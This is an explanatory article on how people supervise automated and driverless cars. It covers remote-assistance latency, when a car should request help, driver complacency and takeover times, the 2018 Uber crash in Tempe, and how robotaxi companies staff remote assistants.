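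People can consent to a plan without understanding it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents to study how time pressure, display design and the type of conflict affected the pilots' ability to make informed decisions about what the automation proposed. A remote assistant who sees a path drawn on a video image has a similar task, and a dangerous path may look safe if the image doesn't show the hazard.

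A supervisor who handles only exceptions can struggle to decide when to intervene. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would handle only the exceptions. They briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the new rules and gave them simulated incidents to resolve together. The controllers found early intervention hard to justify, and it added to their workload, but intervening late meant taking over a situation that was already getting worse.

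If the driver behind the lorry cancels whenever the indicator comes on, she will cancel many good lane changes. If she waits to see whether the car has noticed the motorcycle, she may have only half a second left to cancel. Supervising this way also requires steady attention, which people are poor at maintaining when a machine is nearly always right.

### How far does the car travel while it waits?

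Remote staff also face latency, the time a signal takes to travel between them and the car, in addition to their own response time. Waymo reported a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 35 mph, a car travels roughly 4.7 metres during a signal's round trip to a US centre and 7.8 metres during one to a centre abroad.

The other companies' figures come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, in which Senator Edward J. Markey's office combines the letters with later correspondence. The distances below assume the signal takes equally long in each direction, except for Motional, which gave separate figures.

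| Company | Reported latency | Distance at 35 mph during a round trip |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 3.1–4.4 m, 15.6 m at worst |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | 4.7 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | 5.9 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 6.3 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | 7.8 m |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | 10.4 m at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure | – |

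The comparison is rough because some companies gave a typical latency and others a worst case. The senator's office takes the differences as a sign that each company has set its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

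A remote assistant takes much longer to respond than the signal takes to travel. Waymo says advice arrives on average "a matter of seconds" after a request, including transmission in both directions. If that means five seconds, a car at 35 mph travels 78 metres before the advice arrives. The signal's round trip to an assistant abroad accounts for a tenth of that distance, and moving every remote assistant to the United States would save about three metres.

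Suppose a child runs into the road 30 metres ahead. If the car brakes hard immediately, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it stops in about 17.5 metres. If it first asks a remote assistant in a US centre whether to brake, and the assistant replies instantly, the network delay increases the stopping distance to about 22 metres, so the car still stops in time. If the assistant needs one second to look at the picture and press a button, the car needs about 38 metres to stop and reaches the child at about 23 mph. Even without network delay, a one-second response would mean a stopping distance of 33 metres. If the assistant took five seconds, the car would pass the child's position three seconds before receiving the instruction to brake.

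Confirmation therefore can't protect anyone from an imminent collision. Waymo told the senator that it doesn't design its requests for real-time collision avoidance, which it leaves to the ADS. Just after a crash, a Waymo alert should reach remote staff in about 100 milliseconds so that they can confirm the collision, but the ADS should pull over whether or not they confirm it.

A car that asks a person for confirmation needs a safe state in which to wait for the answer. Usually the car is stationary, and Motional says that its interactions typically take place at a standstill or at very low speed. Following the lorry at a safe distance would also be safe, but stopping in a freeway lane or in front of a fire engine would not. The state has to remain safe until the answer arrives, which can take much longer than usual when many cars ask at once, as Waymo's did during a blackout in San Francisco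 in December 2025. The car at the Austin school bus had a safe place to wait, but it left because the answer it received was wrong.

### When is a question worth asking?

Even with a safe place to wait, a car that asked about every plastic bag would hold up traffic and exhaust its remote staff. A simple rule compares what the answer is worth with what the delay costs. Let p be the chance that the car gets the decision wrong by itself, q the chance that it goes wrong after a person answers, L the loss from an error and D the cost of the delay. If the car decides alone, its expected loss is pL. If it asks, the expected loss is qL + D. It should ask when the second figure is smaller, which means:

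(p − q)L > D

With invented numbers, let p = 0.01, q = 0.002 and L = 1,000. The answer is worth (0.01 − 0.002) × 1,000 = 8, so the car should ask if it is waiting in a quiet side street and D is 5, but not if it is blocking a tram line and D is 20.

When the car decides alone, as in the second result, it can still take another route or choose the more cautious option. The quality of the person's answer also matters under this rule. If a blurred video feed raises q to 0.006, the answer is worth only 4, and asking is no longer justified even in the side street. If the person is more likely to be wrong than the car, asking does harm at any speed.

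Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar rule in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, although the adviser is a machine. They designed a car that can consult a large but slow vision-language model in a data centre, and they argue that it should do so only when the answer could change its plan. For example, an unidentifiable object far off to the side may not affect the car's path, but a small doubt about the width of the gap beside a parked van may decide whether the car passes.

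To tell these cases apart, their system generates several plausible versions of the scene and runs the planner on each. It then compares the resulting costs with the cost of the cautious plan it would otherwise follow. Suppose the cautious plan has a cost of 40. In half the versions the gap is wide enough and the cost falls to 20, and in the other half it stays at 40. The average reduction is 10, or 25%, and Chen and colleagues call this percentage the expected planning gain. The car sends a query only if the gain exceeds the costs of the query and the expected delay by a set margin, and only if the answer can arrive before the car has to decide.

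In a driving simulator, this halved the number of unnecessary queries compared with asking at fixed intervals, raised the rate of successful trips by more than 6%, and cut travel time by up to 26.2% when there were moving obstacles. But the researchers assume that an answer that arrives in time is more accurate than the car's own judgement (q < p in the rule above). A company that relies on human assistants would have to test that assumption.

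*When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies much the same test to an off-road vehicle that can ask a drone for an aerial map. The vehicle requests the map only if resolving a particular uncertainty would improve its route. It considers a request only after its navigation has been poor for some time, so that a brief disturbance doesn't send the drone up. A robotaxi blocked by a van that may soon drive off could similarly wait before asking for help, provided the car is somewhere safe.

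### How does the car know that it is unsure?

To use any such rule, the car needs an estimate of p, its chance of being wrong. One source is perception, where a detector usually gives each object it finds a confidence score. Chen and colleagues' system flags objects that score below a threshold, but a flag alone doesn't trigger a query, because the object may not matter.

The planner can supply another estimate. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a car with a driver on board. It measures how much the candidate trajectories differ at one moment, which is a lot if half of them pass the double-parked van and half wait behind it. It also measures how much the average trajectory changes from one camera frame to the next, to detect when the planner keeps switching between plans. The system requests human input as soon as a weighted average of the two measures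 crosses a threshold. In simulation, the car had fewer collisions with this system than when it drove by itself.

A planner that generates only one trajectory, as Alpamayo 1 does by default, has no spread to measure, though changes in that trajectory over time may still reveal uncertainty. Agreement between trajectories can also be misleading. If the perception software has missed an oncoming car, every candidate trajectory may pass the van in frame after frame, so the score stays low and the car doesn't request human input.

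*CoSel* (2026) gives an idea of how often software can be wrong in this way. It tested 15 constant-speed trajectories at each of 5,962 moments from simulated drives, and compared each trajectory's predicted risk with how often it led to contact with another road user. With only the car's own detections, 7.1% of the trajectories with a predicted risk of zero hit someone. Adding detections from roadside sensors reduced that to 2.9%, and using all sources, including the plans that other road users shared, reduced it to 2.4%. These are not crash rates, since a real planner would brake or steer instead of holding a constant speed.

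If the true risk in the invented example were 7.1%, an answer would be worth (0.071 − 0.002) × 1,000 = 69, enough to justify the question even on the tram line. But a car that estimates p as zero would calculate the value as (0 − 0.002) × 1,000 = −2 and never ask. The same software overestimated risk in the middle of its range. With the roadside sensors included, a predicted risk of 0.35 corresponded to an actual frequency of 0.24. A car with these estimates would ask some needless questions and fail to ask in some of the cases where it most needed help.

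Better detection alone won't necessarily prevent collisions. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated encounters in which another road user threatens a collision. The driving model DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user before 95.9% of its collisions, and a second model, SparseDrive, before 95.8%. Detection was best when the threat came from the side, yet the car still crashed in half of those encounters. A car that asked for help only when it was unsure what it was looking at would probably have asked in few of these cases. Measuring disagreement among the planner's trajectories might have caught more of them, but only if the trajectories diverged before the planner made its mistake.

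Dekker and Woods call a disturbance in the process an anomaly, and reserve the word exception for a judgement that whoever is in charge is not handling it well, or soon won't be. Software can detect an anomaly such as the double-parked van. The exception is the car's failure to deal with the van properly, which is hard for the car to recognise because it has to use the same software that is failing. They also warned that a device that calls the supervisor at a fixed threshold typically does so too early or too late.

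A safety driver who is paying attention can notice a mistake that the car has not detected. Remote assistants who wait for requests generally can't, because they aren't looking at the car until it sends one. A developer can narrow this gap by programming the car to request help in certain situations regardless of its confidence level, such as at every stopped school bus. These requests always cause some delay, often when the car was already right, and they help only if the person's answer is better than the car's.

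## How well does a person in the car supervise it?

Someone in the driver's seat can catch a mistake that the car has not detected, but only if they keep watching the road when nothing seems to need attention. The owner of a Level 2 car has to do this on every trip. A Level 3 driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A safety driver is paid to watch the road, often for hours on the same few streets. Long before self-driving cars existed, psychologists had doubts about how well people do this kind of monitoring.

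### Why watching is harder than driving

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The person then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and the automation makes both jobs harder. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

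Staying attentive is hard when little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made their staff write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, but this didn't work well because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

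Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice and because the person has lost track of events. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who has been reading messages on a motorway takes the wheel before she knows that a van is coming up in the next lane or that the road has been slippery since the last bridge, which she would have known if she had been steering. She is also likely to have to take over at an unusually difficult moment, when she would benefit from more skill than average.

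Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a tyre is slowly losing air, the steering software may correct for the pull to one side and keep the car in the middle of its lane. The driver feels nothing odd until the software can no longer compensate.

Greater reliability doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and its wary driver misses one error in 1,000, leaving one uncorrected error per 100,000 miles. An improved version errs only once every 10,000 miles, but its trusting driver misses one error in five, leaving one per 50,000 miles. In this invented example, the software is a hundred times better, but the car and driver together are twice as dangerous. With real numbers, the combination could turn out safer or more dangerous. But it is well established that people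 detect failures less well when failures are rare, according to the research review in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Researchers call this effect automation complacency.

### What drivers do at Level 2

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) filmed 29 drivers around Boston, who each borrowed one of two Volvo S90s for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. The researchers counted how often drivers did things that needed both their eyes and a hand, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming.

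Drivers did more of these things with Pilot Assist than when driving unassisted. Two groups of ten people each became more distracted in the second fortnight than in the first. Throughout the study, the third group, of nine, was distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on. This group had the newest software, with clearer and more insistent reminders to hold the wheel, but it also drove more on highways, and its training had emphasised the benefits of the system. The study can't separate the effects of these differences, so it doesn't show whether the reminders made distraction worse.

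An earlier study of ten drivers found a larger difference. After a month, drivers were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. But driving with no hands on the wheel is rare. In the later study, each group did it for less than 1% of its total highway driving time.

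A companion study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system monitored attention only by measuring the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) reports that the drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In roughly half of the warnings, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

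Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they had before a reminder escalated. They also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder. Like the plant operators with their logs, they could do what was supposed to prove they were attentive without being attentive. The reminders did change the drivers' behaviour, as the study's lead author, Alexandra Mueller, pointed out, but mostly for the worse.

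Averages also hide large differences between people. Sixteen warnings ended with the driver locked out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip, and 12 of those involved one person. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, likewise notes that people vary greatly in their ability to stay attentive enough to take over promptly. A system that works for a typical driver may therefore fail for the drivers who need it most.

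### What a camera can and cannot see

A camera above the dashboard is an obvious improvement on a steering-wheel sensor because it can detect that the driver has been looking at her lap for three seconds. Tesla began using its cabin camera to monitor drivers in 2021. In 2024 it started dropping the steering-wheel reminder in its more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as long as the camera detected that the driver was watching the road. Drivers had learned to satisfy the reminder by nudging the wheel, but dropping it made supervision depend much more on the camera.

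Good hardware is of little use if the company sets loose rules. In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version of its software would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. This seems a poor basis for relaxing the rule, because the software that judges the traffic is the same software the driver is supposed to be checking. Weak monitoring is common elsewhere too. The car news site Motor1 (2024) reported that IIHS rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems and gave most of them poor marks.

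A driver can also look straight at the road while thinking about something else. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025) tests whether eye movements reveal this. Its 29 participants drove a simulator with and without a distracting mental task, in simpler and more complex traffic, and with and without adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The variation in traffic is needed because a busy road changes where people look even when they are concentrating. A monitor tuned on empty roads could classify a careful driver in heavy traffic as distracted, or a distracted one as careful.

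The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has spent years investigating whether Tesla does enough to keep its drivers attentive. In its Autopilot investigation, it counted 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit something ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the software's checks on drivers. In April 2024 the regulator closed the investigation and opened a new one into whether the recall had worked.

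Later investigations deal with Full Self-Driving. One began in October 2024 after crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. Another, opened in October 2025, covered about 2.9 million cars and followed reports that they had run red lights or entered opposing lanes. In the second investigation, the regulator also asked whether drivers had any warning or enough time to intervene. Even a fully attentive driver can't prevent a collision if the car enters the wrong lane half a second before it meets another vehicle.

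### How quickly can a driver take over?

Researchers judge a Level 3 driver by how fast she can return to driving. They usually measure the time from a takeover request, such as a chime, to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of Level 2 and higher automation with 4,556 participants. The mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels 83 metres in 2.72 seconds.

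Much of this range reflects what the experimenters asked for. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and saw no need to hurry, and across the studies people took longer when they had more time. Taking longer is often sensible, because a driver can use the extra seconds to check her mirrors and adjust her seat. A quick response may also be a bad one, such as a violent swerve.

Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over, and a car at 110 km/h travels 41 metres in that time. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over than the first, and age made no clear difference. They took about 1.4 seconds longer to respond to a request that only appeared on a screen than to one with a sound or vibration, though few studies compared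 them directly.

The average takeover time is a poor guide to safety because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. If 98 drivers out of 100 take 2.5 seconds and the other two take 15, the mean is 2.75 seconds, almost the same as in the meta-analysis. With ten seconds' notice, the two slow drivers would still not have taken over when the car reached its limit. Some experiments also left out participants who never responded, so their averages are too low.

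Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People may react more slowly in a simulator than on a road because nobody can get hurt. But they also know that they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen within the hour, often more than once, which may make them react faster. An owner may go for months without an urgent request, and no simulator session can reproduce the trust that builds up over a year of uneventful commuting. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so Zhang and colleagues trust the direction of their findings, such as the harm done by handheld devices, more than the exact number of seconds.

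Recordings from real roads avoid some of these problems. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from Level 2 systems. They excluded planned manoeuvres such as turns and stops at red lights, which left 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, rather than waiting for a request. Drivers seem to have reacted partly to how the car was driving, since takeovers were more likely when the car in front was growing larger in view faster than it would have if a human had been driving.

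The danger often continued to grow after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the one in front if neither changed speed. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second gives a time to collision of three seconds. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers in which the gap was still closing, time to collision was lowest after the system had switched off. When the driver braked, average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Measuring only how long the driver takes to touch the pedal misses this later danger.

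The clips contain video of the road but not of the driver, so they can't show whether the driver was looking at a phone. They also start from a takeover, so they leave out cases where the driver never noticed the hazard. Many came from enthusiasts who had fitted recording equipment to their cars and shared the data, and who may pay more attention than most drivers.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Uber was testing an automated driving system on public roads in Tempe, using a modified Volvo XC90. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the front. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when Elaine Herzberg walked across the road ahead of it, pushing a bicycle, at a point with no crosswalk. The car struck and killed her.

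NTSB investigators reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and its interior camera.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
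| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" several times | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, soon predicted to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; steering round is no longer possible | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
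| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver steers | Turns the wheel |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object. It was designed to predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had classified them as a pedestrian and tracked them continuously, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

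When the system finally detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it didn't brake, because Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause to prevent hard braking on false alarms. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over, but the system didn't alert her when the pause began.

After the pause, the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but only if that would prevent the collision. If braking would only reduce the severity of the impact, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began, and stopping in that distance would have required about 8.4 metres per second squared. The brakes could manage about 9 on that road, so the car could just have stopped if full braking had been instantaneous. Uber's software also limited the increase in braking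 to 5 metres per second squared each second. It therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach its own maximum, which was more time than remained before the impact.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in an independent track test, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed down greatly.

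That left Vasquez as the main protection in an emergency. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone, and that the television programme was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat.

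The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that could prevent the crash. Vasquez had only one second because she had been looking away from the road. Her distraction went well beyond the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described, since she had apparently chosen to have a video on. The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, but she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. After so many uneventful trips, she may have come to see little risk in looking away.

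Uber had made that easier. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried a second employee who recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave the safety driver a tablet for this and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber also filmed its drivers but seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash, and at the end of 2017 she had received an award for her performance.

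The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame.

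### Do trained safety drivers do better?

The Tempe crash is the best-known failure of a safety driver, but it would be unfair to judge the whole practice by it. Between September 2016 and that crash, Uber's cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. A test car struck something in only two. One hit a bent post, and the other hit a parked car when the safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. In the remaining two, a passing pedestrian vandalised the car.

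Waymo has published stronger evidence than a list of crashes, because it includes an estimate of what the drivers contributed. In 2020 it released data on about six million miles of automated driving in Arizona, nearly all with a trained driver in the car. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, none of which caused severe injuries. Waymo counted another 29 in simulations of what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over. By that estimate, the drivers prevented more contacts than occurred, though Waymo made the estimate itself and had to guess how other road users would have behaved.

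Serious crashes are too rare for such records to prove much. People in the United States drive very roughly 80 million miles for each road death. If a programme covers six million miles without a death, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of miles) excludes only death rates above about one per two million miles. Uber's record also looked reassuring until March 2018, by which time its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

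Safety drivers can also make up for gaps that the engineers left. Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing in the middle of the road, and Uber trained them for it, even though its software was not properly designed to handle such pedestrians. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more generally that specialists too often treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, when their safety measures depend on it. The same freedom to adapt let Vasquez look at a phone, so a company has to leave its staff room for judgement while checking that they exercise it.

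Uber tried to do this when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause and tested at no more than 25 mph. These measures address the causes the NTSB identified, but Uber introduced them all at once, so their separate effects are unknown. The owner of an ordinary Level 2 car has no second person, shift limit or supervisor, so the record of professional safety drivers is weak evidence of how well she will supervise it.

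Robotaxi companies still put staff in cars when they test new software or prepare to open in a new city. Waymo generally starts with trained specialists behind the wheel and removes them later. Tesla opened its Austin service to passengers in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its employees sat in the driver's seat. The choice of seat matters because a monitor on the passenger side can tell the car to stop but can't easily reach the steering wheel. Stopping may not be enough if the car is drifting towards a cyclist with another car close behind.

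## How does a remote assistant answer a driverless car's question?

When a driverless car can't make sense of a street, it has to ask someone elsewhere. Suppose the car taking the passenger to the railway station reaches the next street, where workers have dug up part of the road and set out a slanting line of cones. The line could mean the left lane is closed, or that both lanes bend left around the hole. Waymo's *Fleet response* uses a similar example, in which the car contacts a remote assistant to confirm which lane the cones close.

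Most of what outsiders know about these exchanges comes from the companies. The fullest account is in seven letters that Senator Markey received from them in February and March 2026. Lawyers and government relations staff signed most of the letters. The companies were answering a critic who doubted how much of the driving the cars do themselves, so they had an interest in making the assistant's role sound small.

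### One session from start to finish

The car usually triggers a session. At Tesla, a passenger can also start one by asking for help, and the assistant then talks to her over the car's audio. Tesla's assistants can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it.

A Motional car normally stops while it waits for an answer. A Waymo car keeps assessing the street and may resolve the question itself before anyone answers, for example if it detects two other cars following the cones round to the left. But a Waymo car that asks for confirmation at a traffic light without power waits until an assistant has dealt with the request, according to the company's January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026).

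At Waymo, software sends the request to an available assistant who is certified to handle it. Assistants take a separate test for each type of request, and their accounts give them access only to the tools they have qualified to use. For example, someone who has qualified only to check cabins can't draw a path around traffic cones.

The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. She can rewind the video, which helps if a lorry has just pulled up in front of a sign that explained the traffic cones. Zoox also shows its assistants the car's planned actions and lets them hear the sounds it picks up. If the car has made a mistake, the video is more useful than the 3D picture, because any object the car has missed will also be missing from the picture.

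The question is usually narrow. In Austin, the car's question was about a school bus, and the assistant only had to answer yes or no. A Motional car sends a plan, which the assistant approves or replaces. A narrow question is quick to answer, but the assistant may have no easy way to tell the car that something else in the scene matters more.

When the answer arrives, the car checks it against the current scene. In an example Waymo gives from a 2024 video, an assistant had suggested a route, but a cyclist was about to ride across it, so the car waited. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the assistant proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

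According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. An Aurora truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so, and Nuro designed its software to override input that could create a risk. Zoox says its cars also override advice based on an out-of-date picture.

This check should work well for things the car can detect itself, such as the cyclist. It is weaker on the question the car asked. If the assistant says the left lane is open when workers have closed it, the lane may still look clear for the next 50 metres, leaving the car no independent basis for rejecting the answer.

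If the car still can't continue, it stays where it is, and Waymo may send someone to drive it away by hand.

The companies keep records of these sessions. Aurora starts recording when an assistant opens the software and links the session to the assistant's user ID. May Mobility adds each suggestion to the vehicle's log and records its assistants' screens throughout their shifts, but it doesn't keep the car's raw data after the session. Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. After a crash, such records should let investigators compare what the assistant saw with how she answered.

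### How much can an answer change?

A remote assistant's answers range from those that barely affect the driving to those that determine where the car goes next. The table lists the main kinds of input in rough order of influence.

| Input | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the cabin | Whether a passenger has left, or left a mess | Whether the car can take its next ride |
| Labelling the scene | Which lane the cones are closing | A fact on which the car bases its plan |
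| Approving the car's plan | Agreeing to an unusual manoeuvre at a drop-off point | Whether the manoeuvre goes ahead |
| Closing or requesting a lane | Marking the left lane as closed | Which manoeuvres remain available |
| Proposing a path | A way around an obstacle | The manoeuvre itself |

These inputs affect different parts of the planning process. In the simple planner described earlier, a label would correct an estimate, such as the risk of using the left lane. Marking a lane as closed would work more like a hard constraint, removing every trajectory that uses that lane. A proposed path would give the planner a candidate it might never have generated. This comparison is approximate because the companies don't publish exactly how their planners use this information.

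A label from a remote assistant can still affect the car's behavior more than a detailed path, which has no effect if the car rejects it. In Austin, the answer was a single fact about a bus, and it removed the car's reason for waiting.

Some answers also give a car permission to do what its developer normally rules out. Waymo's cars don't usually drive across private driveways, but Waymo gives an example in which an assistant guides a car onto one to make way for a truck on a narrow, blocked street. May Mobility's assistants can similarly approve choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. The developer can't foresee every blocked street, so it makes sense to let a person grant exceptions. But that person then has to judge whether the reason for the rule still applies, as it would if a child or a child's bicycle were on the driveway.

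An assistant may also be able to change the car's goal. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on driverless cars, includes the ability to give a vehicle "revised goals or tasks" in its definition of remote assistance. Tesla's staff can change a car's destination or a stop on the way, which is a decision at Michon's strategic layer, above the choice of a lane or a path. In rare cases they can also drive the car themselves at low speed, which is remote driving.

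Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, objects to the way companies play down remote assistants' jobs. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that Waymo's assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though they don't have full remote control. Waymo responds that the automated driving system (ADS) makes every driving decision and treats the assistants' input as advice.

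The disagreement is about whether driving means operating the car or deciding what it should do. A remote assistant who reports a dirty seat isn't driving in either sense, but one who draws a path around an obstacle is doing some of a driver's tactical planning, even if the ADS follows the path and handles the brakes. Koopman's description fits the assistant who draws the path fairly well, and it fits best when the car won't move until the assistant answers.

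### Who answers?

The companies draw on quite different workforces. The table combines their letters with what they later told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | Where assistants work | Driving licence | Usual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | US | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Motional | Las Vegas | US, except for a few people with disabilities | Not given |
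| Nuro | United States | US | Not given |
| Tesla | Austin; Palo Alto, California | US, held for at least three years | About 7.5 hours at the desk |
| Waymo | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | From the country where they work | 9 hours |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Required | Not given |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and no other company in the table employs any abroad. The senator's office calls this a risky practice, partly because a foreign licence doesn't show that someone knows American traffic rules. TechSpot reports that Tesla has also argued for American staff, saying they know local rules better and have better network connections. Tesla competes with Waymo, so it has a commercial reason to argue this.

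Waymo says its assistants abroad train on US road rules, speak English to at least an upper-intermediate level and have clean driving records. Collisions and other complex emergencies go instead to an Event Response Team based entirely in the United States.

A US licence is a modest safeguard because traffic rules vary from state to state. A driver who qualified in Michigan may never have learned a particular Texas rule. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan, not the Philippines. One error can't show that location makes no difference, but it suggests that moving the work to the United States wouldn't be enough to prevent such mistakes. Waymo could help settle whether location matters by publishing error rates for each centre.

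Motional trains its remote assistants for about 60 days, with classroom lessons, practice on a closed course and supervised work. May Mobility's trainees start with simulations and a course of several days, then assist real vehicles, first away from public roads and later on them under supervision. Waymo's trainees watch experienced assistants and practise on recordings of real events. Every assistant must recertify every six months, and any assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until they have retrained.

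Several companies also measure how quickly their assistants work. Waymo assesses them on correctness and handling time, and Motional on whether they complete a request and how long they take to connect and resolve it. Speed matters because a slow answer may leave a car blocking a lane, but an assistant who knows her employer is timing her may be less inclined to rewind the video and look again.

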